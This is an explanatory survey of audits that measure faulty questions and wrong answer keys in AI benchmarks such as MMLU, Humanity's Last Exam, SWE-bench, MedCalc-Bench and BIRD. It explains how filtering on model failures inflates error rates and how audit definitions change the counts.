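MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject, a sample called MMLU-Redux. The experts looked for each question's original source and compared the answer there with MMLU's answer key. If they could not find the source, they consulted textbooks, government websites and similar references.

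"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions, or about 910, are faulty. The 95% range from sampling error alone is roughly 5.5% to 7.5%.

| Fault | Share of all questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | A question refers to "equation 16" but does not include it |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | The key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same |
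| Wrong key | 1.42% | The source gives B as the answer, but MMLU gives C |
| No correct option | 0.62% | Someone cut five options to four and dropped the right one |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | Software split one option into two |

Only about a fifth of the faulty questions therefore have a wrong key in the strict sense.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions in the sample of 100. The key was wrong for 33 of them, and 14 were unclear. One answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the questions with wrong keys are easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect mistakes in copying the questions from a textbook.

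Virology has only 166 questions, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the faults in MMLU. Professional law accounts for about three tenths, because it has 1,534 questions and 18% of its sample was faulty. Most of the faulty law questions had more than one correct option. The law questions also do not clearly distinguish between jurisdictions. The experts found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

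The experts sometimes disagreed about which questions were faulty. Three of them labelled the same questions in five subjects with many faults, and their kappa for whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. In virology it was 0.67, which means that two experts would disagree on about one question in six if each called 57% of the questions faulty.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked the 100 high school mathematics questions and disagreed with the experts on one, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. MMLU-Redux lists only one wrong answer key in that subject, which may be this one.

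Faulty questions can change scores a lot. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 without faults. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among the ten to joint first. But with only 43 questions, the best and worst models were just three answers apart, so the new ranking is not reliable either.

### Fifteen older tests, cleaned

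When models score about 90% to 95% on a test, developers tend to attribute the remaining errors to the answer key and move on to a harder test. To find out how many of those errors came from the models, Vendrow and colleagues tried to make fifteen such tests "platinum", meaning clean enough that a perfect score is possible. They gave each question to several models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

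| Tests | Questions checked | Removed | Answer corrected | Share of model errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (three tests) | 750 | 193 | 16 | 77–91% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| Other simple arithmetic (three tests) | 442 | 21 | 3 | 89–93% |
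| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| Logic puzzles (three tests) | 600 | 9 | 0 | 0–24% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

In these fourteen tests, 11% of the questions were faulty, but fewer than one in ten of the faults was a wrong answer to a sound question. In one such question, from SVAMP, someone has 14 bags of cookies, but the answer key gives the number of bags as 2. The fifteenth test consists of questions about photographs. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of its 600 questions, including one about whether a baby was wearing socks, which the picture didn't show.

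The reading comprehension tests had high rates of faulty questions because many questions were so open that no list could cover every acceptable answer. SQuAD2.0, one of these tests, also includes questions that are meant to be unanswerable from the passage. A worker wrote one of these by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" The logic puzzles had few or no faults because a program had generated them along with their answers.

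After the revision, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on Winograd. The remaining errors were the models' own. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that 4,422 students would fill exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so faulty questions probably cause a larger share of their errors.

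### Labels for factual consistency

TRUE combines eleven datasets of text pairs, each pair labeled "consistent" or "inconsistent" according to whether one text supports the other. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) drew 160 pairs from each of four of these datasets and had four language models label them. Where the models' combined verdict contradicted the original label, two of the researchers judged the pair again without seeing the label or the models' verdict.

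| Dataset | Type of text | Models contradicted the label | Researchers found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one mislabelled pair, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" is labelled "inconsistent".

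When the models contradicted a label, the researchers sided with the models a little under half the time, so a contradiction by itself was weak evidence of an error. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong. The researchers agreed with each other on 76% of the disputed pairs before discussing them and on 93% afterwards.

Nahum and colleagues counted every label that the models supported as correct, so the error rates in the last column are probably too low. This rule also favours the models in scoring. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% on the original labels to 83% on the corrected ones, while a smaller model trained on the original kind of labels fell from 76% to 73%. Corrections could only move labels towards the combined verdict of four models, including GPT-4. If the combined verdict and the original label were both wrong, nobody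 re-examined the label, and any model that made the same mistake was marked correct. Some of GPT-4's ten-point gain is surely real, but this method was very unlikely to lower its score.

### A test based on stronger and weaker models

When a strong model's answer differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong or the question may be hard. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, distinguish these cases by also looking at weaker models. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones do, whereas they should match a wrong key less often.

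The two researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, applied this idea to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven test sets. They used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model matches the key:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general ability, estimated from its answers across the tests. The other four numbers describe the item: *b* is its difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the probability of matching the key changes with ability. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, which might be 25% on a question with four options, and a very strong model does so with probability *d*.

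Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1, so that it rises towards certainty as ability increases, and once with *d* fixed at 0, so that it falls from *c* towards zero. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted the answers better, and a larger difference in fit is stronger evidence. Their threshold for closer inspection was a difference of 0.05 per model on a logarithmic scale. Over 114 models, that makes the observed answers about 300 times as likely under the falling curve as under the rising one, if the models answered independently. Models that share training data do not answer independently, so the real evidence is weaker.

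Before fitting the curves, the researchers set aside 1,822 items, mostly those on which all the models gave the same answer. In 27 cases, that shared answer contradicted the answer key. The researchers read these 27 items themselves and judged that the key was wrong in 22 and that the right answer was a matter of taste in the other five.

Of the other 19,164 items, the test flagged 874. According to the reference verdicts, 81% of the flagged items were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. "Subjective" means both answers were acceptable. A simpler rule, flagging the 874 items that the ten strongest models most often got "wrong", was right 79% of the time. Most of the information therefore comes from strong models' disagreement with the test set's answers, and the curve adds a little.

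Land and Bikel do not state the overall share of faulty items, but these rates imply that it was about 6.6%. About 710 of the flagged items were faulty, as were about 550 (3%) of the 18,290 unflagged items, for a total of about 1,260. Because the 3% is rounded, the overall share could be anywhere from 6.1% to 7.0%. More than two fifths of the faulty items were unflagged.

The result is close to the estimate for MMLU, probably by coincidence, since the tests and the definitions of a fault differ. It is far below the 18.4% of randomly sampled labels that Gemini marked as wrong in the test split of Anthropic's preference data.

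GPT-5.4 supplied the reference verdicts after reading each item with up to three arguments from other models for the key and up to three against it. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out hardly changed which items looked most suspicious. A bias it shares with other strong models is a bigger concern, because it would affect both the flags and the verdicts and make the 81% too high. Land and Bikel also read about 520 of the most strongly flagged items themselves. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many faults accurately but sometimes upheld the key when the choice was a matter of taste. They did not publish an error rate based on their own reading.

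The test can also flag a question whose answer key is correct. On some hard questions, weak models guess while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same pattern as an error in the key. This may explain why the test flagged six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts wrote and validated that set, so the researchers assumed its keys were correct.

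### Faults in tests for reward models

Four of the seven test sets measure how well reward models, or language models acting as judges, distinguish the chosen answer from one or more rejected ones. Land and Bikel's test flagged items in these four sets far more often than it flagged mathematics questions.

| Test set | Items analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH, as multiple choice | 6,157 | 0.4% |
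| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 3.6% |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 4.0% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 6.5% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 8.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 10.1% |

The most common source of error was a mechanical rule for marking the better answer. In RM-Bench's chat items, the rejected answer is a copy of the chosen one with factual errors added. The hardest version pairs a very short chosen answer with a long, formatted rejected one, to test whether a reward model scores substance above style. But shortening an answer can remove its substance, as in one item where the task is to write a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The chosen answer restates the task in one sentence, while the rejected answer contains working code. The test flagged 32% of the hard chat items, although people had verified the original pairs.

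Some labels in RewardBench came from GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 gave a higher score to a long answer about business etiquette in Japan, which included the claim that women are expected to lead meetings, than to a shorter, more accurate one.

Other errors came from older tests. A GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but GSM8K lists 150. When other researchers turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, they kept 150 as the answer, and 240 is not among the options.

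Wrong answers can carry over when one test set reuses another's questions. One question, used in three tests, asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The original source correctly gives 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, added more options and marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench then reused the question and labelled an answer of 198.7 as better than one of 202.7, although both are wrong. Gema and colleagues also found that errors from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro.

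The remaining flagged items had no single best answer. In one, two options differ only by a space. In another, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. The answer key gives $75, based on $30 for every later hour, but most models doubled the price each hour and answered $105. Land and Bikel point out that such items may do little harm in training, but in a test each one counts for or against a model.

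Wrong labels can even raise a reward model's score if it has learned to reproduce them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on RewardBench 2, agreed with the labels on 78% of the strongly flagged preference items, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests. Land and Bikel could not tell which because the training data are not public.

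### Rates by type of question

The error rate for a single test set can depend heavily on the definition of a fault. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of 300 GSM8K questions (9%), while Land and Bikel's test flagged only five of 1,296 in the multiple-choice version. Vendrow and colleagues removed any question with a contradiction or a second plausible reading, such as one that has ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end. Land and Bikel's test would not flag such a question if most strong models still guessed the intended answer. Multiple choice also hides some ambiguity, because a second reasonable answer may not be among the options.

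In *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) used one method to check the answer keys of seven English datasets before turning the questions into Korean speech tests. GPT-5.4 proposed corrections, and a Gemini model had to confirm each one. How often the keys were wrong depended heavily on the type of question.

| Dataset | Type of question | Items | Wrong or incomplete keys |
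|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | Short factual answer | 1,000 | 13.4% |
| LlamaQ | Short factual answer | 300 | 6.3% |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answer | 1,000 | 2.8% |
| MMSU | Multiple choice | 1,000 | 2.8% |
| SD-QA | Short factual answer | 553 | 1.8% |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple choice | 455 | 0.2% |
| BBH | Reasoning | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The overall error rate across the seven datasets is 4.2%. The paper gives 5.1% because it divides the 221 errors by 4,308 items, but the datasets add up to 5,308. Web Questions accounts for more than half of the errors. The most common problems were lists of accepted answers that were too short and facts that had gone out of date. An answer key might accept only one language for a country with several, or name a city that is no longer the capital. Reasoning puzzles avoid both problems, since all the information is in the question and the answer does not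 change.

No person checked these verdicts on the English answer keys. Requiring two models to agree reduces false alarms but leaves out any error that either model fails to flag, so the true rates may be higher.

Two bilingual annotators judged each of 353 items sampled from the finished Korean tests, which also include new questions about Korean recordings. For 8.8% of the items, at least one annotator thought the intended answer could not be determined. The most common specific reason was a translation error, which correcting the English answer keys could not have prevented.

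## Wrong answers in expert-level and programming tests

An answer key is harder to check when few people know the subject. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test for advanced models, asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Few people besides specialists in bird anatomy could tell whether the key is right. In programming tests, the key is a test program or a database query, and running it does not show whether it matches the task's requirements.

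### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors built it. They wanted a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

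Contributors submitted a question, a short answer and a written solution. Each question first went to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if all the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter and went on to reviewers with graduate degrees.

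The reviewers helped contributors make their questions precise, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify every solution. Experts spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. After the release, the organisers ran a bounty programme for error reports.

This kind of filter selects for wrong answer keys as well as hard questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel treated disagreement between strong models and the key as a warning sign, but HLE required this disagreement before accepting a question.

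Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions and that 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. The models answer 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys correctly, so the filter removes 760 of these and keeps 190. The models hardly ever give the same wrong answer as a key, so the filter also keeps 49 of the 50 questions with wrong keys. The test now has 239 questions, and 20.5% of them have a wrong key. To get back to 5%, reviewers would have to find and remove 39 of the 49.

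Better models make the problem worse. If they answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 of those would survive, and half of the test would have a wrong key. In general,

share wrong after filtering = share wrong before × (survival rate of wrong keys / survival rate of all questions)

About 19% of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to HLE passed the filter, which kept only questions the models failed. If nearly every question with a wrong key passed, the filter made wrong keys about five times as common, and an initial 3% would have become 16%. This estimate is rough, because some attempts may have been new versions of earlier questions. Rewriting can also add wrong keys, since a contributor who changes a question until the models fail may stop at a version that he or she has answered incorrectly.

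### Four counts of the errors in one exam

Before releasing the benchmark, the organisers had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. Organisers, auditors and the question's author then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems, then repeated this with another 200. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a final "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. For a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%.

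In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own software to check the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of 3.7 points. The test's organisers responded with a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

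Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved.

| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | Sample of all subjects | Disagreement remaining after discussion and revision | 15.4% |
| Organisers, later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement among several reviewers | about 18% |
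| Same | Same | At least one dissenting expert | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Publications contradict the answer | 29% ± 3.7 |
| Zhai and colleagues | All | Revised, including changes to the written solution only | 46% |
| Same | All | Unresolved | 28% |

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% probably comes from the rule for settling disputes. Counting every lone objection inflates the error rate. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound questions, at least one will object to 14%. But requiring consensus can hide errors, because reviewers may give way to an author who knows the subject better or argues harder.

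FutureHouse's published examples show that disputes over an answer can be hard to settle. One question asks how long an opened single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable in a sterile environment, and the keyed answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the American standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used at once. An independent expert agreed, which is strong evidence that the key is wrong. Another question asks what adult snakeflies, a kind of insect, eat, and the keyed answer is nectar. The question's author mentions several papers that recorded this, but FutureHouse could not find any. Its failed search is weaker evidence, since a single old paper could prove the author right.

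In several cases, the organisers found that one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had not been able to verify. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to look up. Such an answer may be true, but if nobody else can check it, the test relies on the contributor's word.

### What the Alibaba team changed

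Zhai and colleagues judged each question's wording, answer and written solution separately. Outside experts reviewed all three, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that its wording and answer were sound. For faulty questions, two teams independently proposed repairs, and the internal experts chose one or combined them.

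Some revisions changed only the written solution, which isn't scored, so the 46% is not a rate of wrong answers. The published test scores give a better estimate. On text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the total. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also give 26%. So the team corrected the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions, not counting those it could not resolve.

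The faults differed by subject. The percentages below are shares of the faults the team found in each part of the questions it revised, not shares of all questions.

| Subject | Most common fault in the wording | Answer faults that were simply incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation or formatting that changes the meaning (40%) | 89% |
| Physics | Ambiguity or contradiction (57%) | 80% |
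| Chemistry | Notation or formatting (57%) | 71% |
| Biology and medicine | False premise (33%) | 97% |
| Computer science | Notation or formatting (95%) | 78% |

The team did not accept 1,832 of the questions at first. Among these, it judged 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine to be invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, it could not decide whether roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers were valid. This is partly because the team was cautious and did not try to repair questions in fields where it thought correctness was hard to establish.

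Its corrections may also be open to dispute. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1 because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The team changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

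After the corrections, GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the changed questions correctly, compared with about 40% of the rest. The selection effect would produce a gap like this, because a question with a wrong key can enter the exam without being hard. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as supporting evidence for their corrections. If that pulled some corrections towards the answers models tend to give, it would also raise the score on the changed questions.

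The error rate of GPQA, the graduate-level science test, is less certain. Zhai and colleagues cite a public list of claimed errors in HLE and GPQA, but a list of claims does not establish a rate.

### Medical scores that a model worked out

Some recent answer keys come largely from models. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for bleeding risk. For its answer key, GPT-3.5 matched notes to suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the necessary facts, and short programs did the arithmetic.

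Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test labels with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web for scoring rules. They ran the check five times and flagged a label if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful problem. They flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 types of score.

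They found three kinds of error. GPT-4 sometimes extracted the wrong fact. In one case it recorded a value that no living patient could have, apparently because it confused haemoglobin with albumin. Some programs applied the wrong rule, including one that double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Some questions did not fit the patient, such as one about a correction for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low.

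The researchers then had Gemini recalculate every score without seeing the original label. At least four of five runs gave the same or nearly the same answer for 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and Gemini labeled another 66 unanswerable from the notes. Together these are 27.3% of all cases in the test. This is close to the first count, but Gemini produced both, so a misapplied scoring rule could have affected both in the same way.

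As a more independent check, three physicians worked out the scores for 50 cases, one physician per case, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers matched Gemini's in 37 cases (74%) and the original label in 10 (20%). The 20% is weak evidence about the test as a whole, because the researchers drew these cases from those with the largest disagreements. If the original label were wrong in 80% of all 286 disputed cases, about 22% of the 1,047 labels would be wrong. The original label may be right more often where the disagreement is smaller, but this estimate also leaves out the 160 cases in which Gemini's answers did not match across runs.

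Ye and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can miscalculate or disagree. Many disputes arose because the notes omitted a required value or left an important detail implicit. One physician might assume that an unmentioned test was normal, while another might decline to give a score. A single opinion per case is not enough to measure how often they would differ.

The wrong labels also affected training. The researchers trained one copy of a small open model on the original labels and another on Gemini's. Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases, and after training the first scored 38% and the second 52%. The gap was smaller, at about nine points, on the 887 cases with Gemini's labels. The physicians' cases are the fairer test of which labels were better, since Gemini did not supply the answers, but they exaggerate the benefit because they come from the most disputed part of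 the data.

### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench measures whether models can fix problems in real software. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and writes a change. The change is then checked with tests that the model cannot see. These tests come from the project's own solution, so they may check details that are missing from the description.

OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated that 5% to 10% of these were still flawed. It thought the earlier review was a good reason to trust most of the set, though it found 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved.

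A second audit found many more flaws. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests demanded a particular way of solving the problem. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a working solution with another name would fail.
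- In 26, the tests covered extra features. One description asked for the repair of a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests checked three.
- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, and this selection overrepresents faulty tests for the same reason as in HLE. If none of the other 362 problems had a flaw, the rate for the whole set would be 16%. The true rate is probably higher, because this selection tends to miss tests that are too lenient, which a model can pass every time with an incomplete solution. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

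OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the advice after auditing that test too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers objected much more often that the tests checked too little. This was the fault they chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks in the test, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

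Both counts leave out any broken task that the filter missed. They are also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This estimate may be lower partly because the audit counted only unsolvable tasks, while OpenAI's definition of a broken task also includes those with lenient tests, which are easy to pass.

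Models can pass some tasks that are counted as broken. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must pass at least a third of them even if they solve every sound one. Lenient tests explain some of this, but a model may also guess the detail that the tests require or have seen the solution in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned an option that the hidden tests needed but the description did not require.

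Experienced programmers also disagree about what counts as an acceptable solution. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers judged whether they would accept changes written by models and by humans. They accepted only 68% of the human-written reference solutions, all of which the projects had previously accepted. Some of the rejections may reflect changed standards or a different reviewer. A model that matched the human solutions in quality would therefore score well below 100% with these reviewers.

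### Wrong queries in database tests

In text-to-SQL tests, a model has to turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random questions from the development set of BIRD, a widely used test of this kind, and found 68 errors (34%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 41%). They also examined 109 queries that BIRD's own team had since changed. Of the 166 distinct errors in the combined set, 134 were plainly incorrect queries, 14 were ambiguous questions, and the rest involved false assumptions, inconsistent data or incorrect hints. One of the incorrect queries was meant to return the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary, but it returned only one account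 when several qualified.

Two doctoral students judged each question, and two professors settled their disagreements. The students agreed on 86% of the questions. By the earlier formula for independent errors, each student alone was wrong about 7% of the time. That is far too little to explain an error rate of 34%, unless both students read the questions more strictly than most users would.

To estimate the rate for whole test sets, the researchers had four language models write their own queries, and trained a system to judge from the disagreements which reference queries were wrong. They measured its mistakes on hand-checked samples and corrected for them:

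true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For Spider, an older test, the system flagged 31.4% of the queries. It detected 93% of the known errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound queries, so the estimated share of faulty queries is (0.314 − 0.09) / (0.93 − 0.09), or about 27%. For BIRD it is about 39%.

BIRD's team had tried to fix the problem, releasing an updated set in November 2025 after a review led by five doctoral students and engineers from industry. The update left 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample unchanged. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy figures for their system on the new version imply that 69 of the same 200 queries were wrong. Either many of the changes failed to correct the query or introduced new errors, or the checkers judged some queries differently the second time. The estimated error rate for the whole updated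 set is about 37%, with a range of 30% to 43%.

Other audits of BIRD's development set have put the error rate at 7% and 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to different methods and definitions of an error. An audit's strictness about the number of results could greatly affect its rate, because 71 of the 166 errors they found involved a missing or unnecessary instruction to limit the results or remove duplicates. Some of these mistakes do not affect the score, since a faulty query can still return the right result on the test database.

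That may help explain how leading systems score above 80% on BIRD. If 37% of the reference queries used for those scores are wrong, the systems must match a wrong query on at least 17% of the questions, which is nearly half of the wrong queries. Some of these matches will be harmless, but others may occur because the systems have learned the same mistakes that the query writers made.
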